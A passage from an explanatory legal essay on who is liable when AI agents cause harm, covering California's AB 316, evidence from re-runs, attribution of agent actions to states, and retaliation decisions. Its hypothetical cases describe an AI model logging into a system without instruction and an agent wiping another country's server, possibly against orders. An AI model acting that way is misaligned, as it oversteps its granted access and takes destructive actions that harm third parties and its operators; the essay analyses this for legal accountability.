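California has barred one defence to such a claim. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which the governor approved on October 13, 2025, and which took effect on January 1, 2026, applies to civil lawsuits against anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm. The bill created the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, under which such a defendant may not argue in defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". In the shop's case, neither the shop nor the model's developer could escape liability just by pointing out that the model logged in without being told to.

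The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". It also says accountability passes to the people and organisations behind the AI, but the section's wording does not go that far. The section removes a defence without creating a new ground for suing. C would still have to prove that someone was at fault. The usual basis is the older California rule, summarised in the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025) analysis, that people are responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care. If C sued under a law that requires intent, C would still have to prove intent.

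The section expressly preserves other defences, including evidence about causation and foreseeability. According to PolicyRisk's *California AB 316*, the parties may also present evidence that other people or companies were at fault. Records showing that the model acted without human direction are therefore still useful in court, but for different arguments. The shop could not use the transcript to argue that it is not liable because the agent did it, but could use it, with re-runs, to argue that such a login was too rare for a careful shop to expect, or that the developer knew of the problem and did not disclose it.

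Those re-runs could also be used against the shop. In the invented experiment, the demand for complete tables made the login far more likely. If the shop had seen similar results before the incident, they would be strong evidence of carelessness. If it ran the tests only afterwards, the results would show that its instruction contributed to the harm, but C would still have to establish that a careful operator would have tested the instruction first.

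### Which records matter under each rule

An investigator who knows which claim a victim intends to bring can save the relevant records before anyone deletes them.

| Rule | What must be proved | Most useful records | Less useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| State organ (Articles 4 and 7) | A state body ran the agent in its official capacity | Accounts, payments, ownership of servers, staff records | Prompts, reasoning |
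| Instructions (Article 8) | The state told a private party to do this | Officials' messages to the contractor, compared with the contractor's prompts | Counts of steps |
| Effective control (Article 8) | The state directed this operation | Officials' approvals and interventions during the run | General funding, power to switch the agent off |
| Duty to prevent harm | Officials knew of the danger and could have acted | Warnings, reports and alerts, with dates | Who first had the idea |
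| Employer's liability | An employee committed a wrong in the course of the job | The employee's messages, account and assigned work | The model's reasoning |
| Lack of ordinary care, with AB 316 | Carelessness caused harm that was foreseeable | Permissions, standing instructions, earlier incidents, re-runs | Proof that the model acted alone, if offered as a complete defence |

Legal rules also differ in how strong the evidence must be. In an ordinary civil lawsuit, C has to show only that its account is more likely than not, so a finding that the shop's employee probably ordered the login could win the case. The same degree of confidence that a government had ordered a massacre would fall far short of the International Court's "fully conclusive" standard.

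### Deciding whether to retaliate

Governments may care about intent even where the law assigns responsibility without requiring it. In GCSP's *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (2025), European and Chinese experts separate technical, political and legal attribution, and consider that only legal attribution can establish an internationally wrongful act. But a government responding to an attack also needs to predict what the other side will do next. Suppose an AI agent run by country A's trade ministry wipes a server belonging to country B. If the ministry ordered it, B should expect further attacks and perhaps prepare for them. If the agent acted against orders, A may be as alarmed as B, and a counterattack could start a conflict that neither government wanted.

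Intent can also matter to the law itself. Some obligations, such as the ban on genocide, include it. Countermeasures are otherwise unlawful acts that a wronged state may take in response. The International Law Commission describes them as designed to make the responsible state fulfil its obligations, so they have little left to achieve if A has already shut down the agent and offered compensation.

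However, a government that ordered an attack would have strong reason to blame its agent, and would control most of the records that could contradict that account. B should therefore give little weight to a transcript that A alone supplies. B can also watch whether A stops the agent within hours and lets outsiders examine the system, which would do A little harm if the attack was an accident but a good deal if it was deliberate.

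B can respond before settling the question of intent. Once it has shown that the ministry ran the agent and that the wiping breached an obligation, it can demand that A stop the agent and repair the damage. It can leave any harsher measure until it knows whether someone gave the order.
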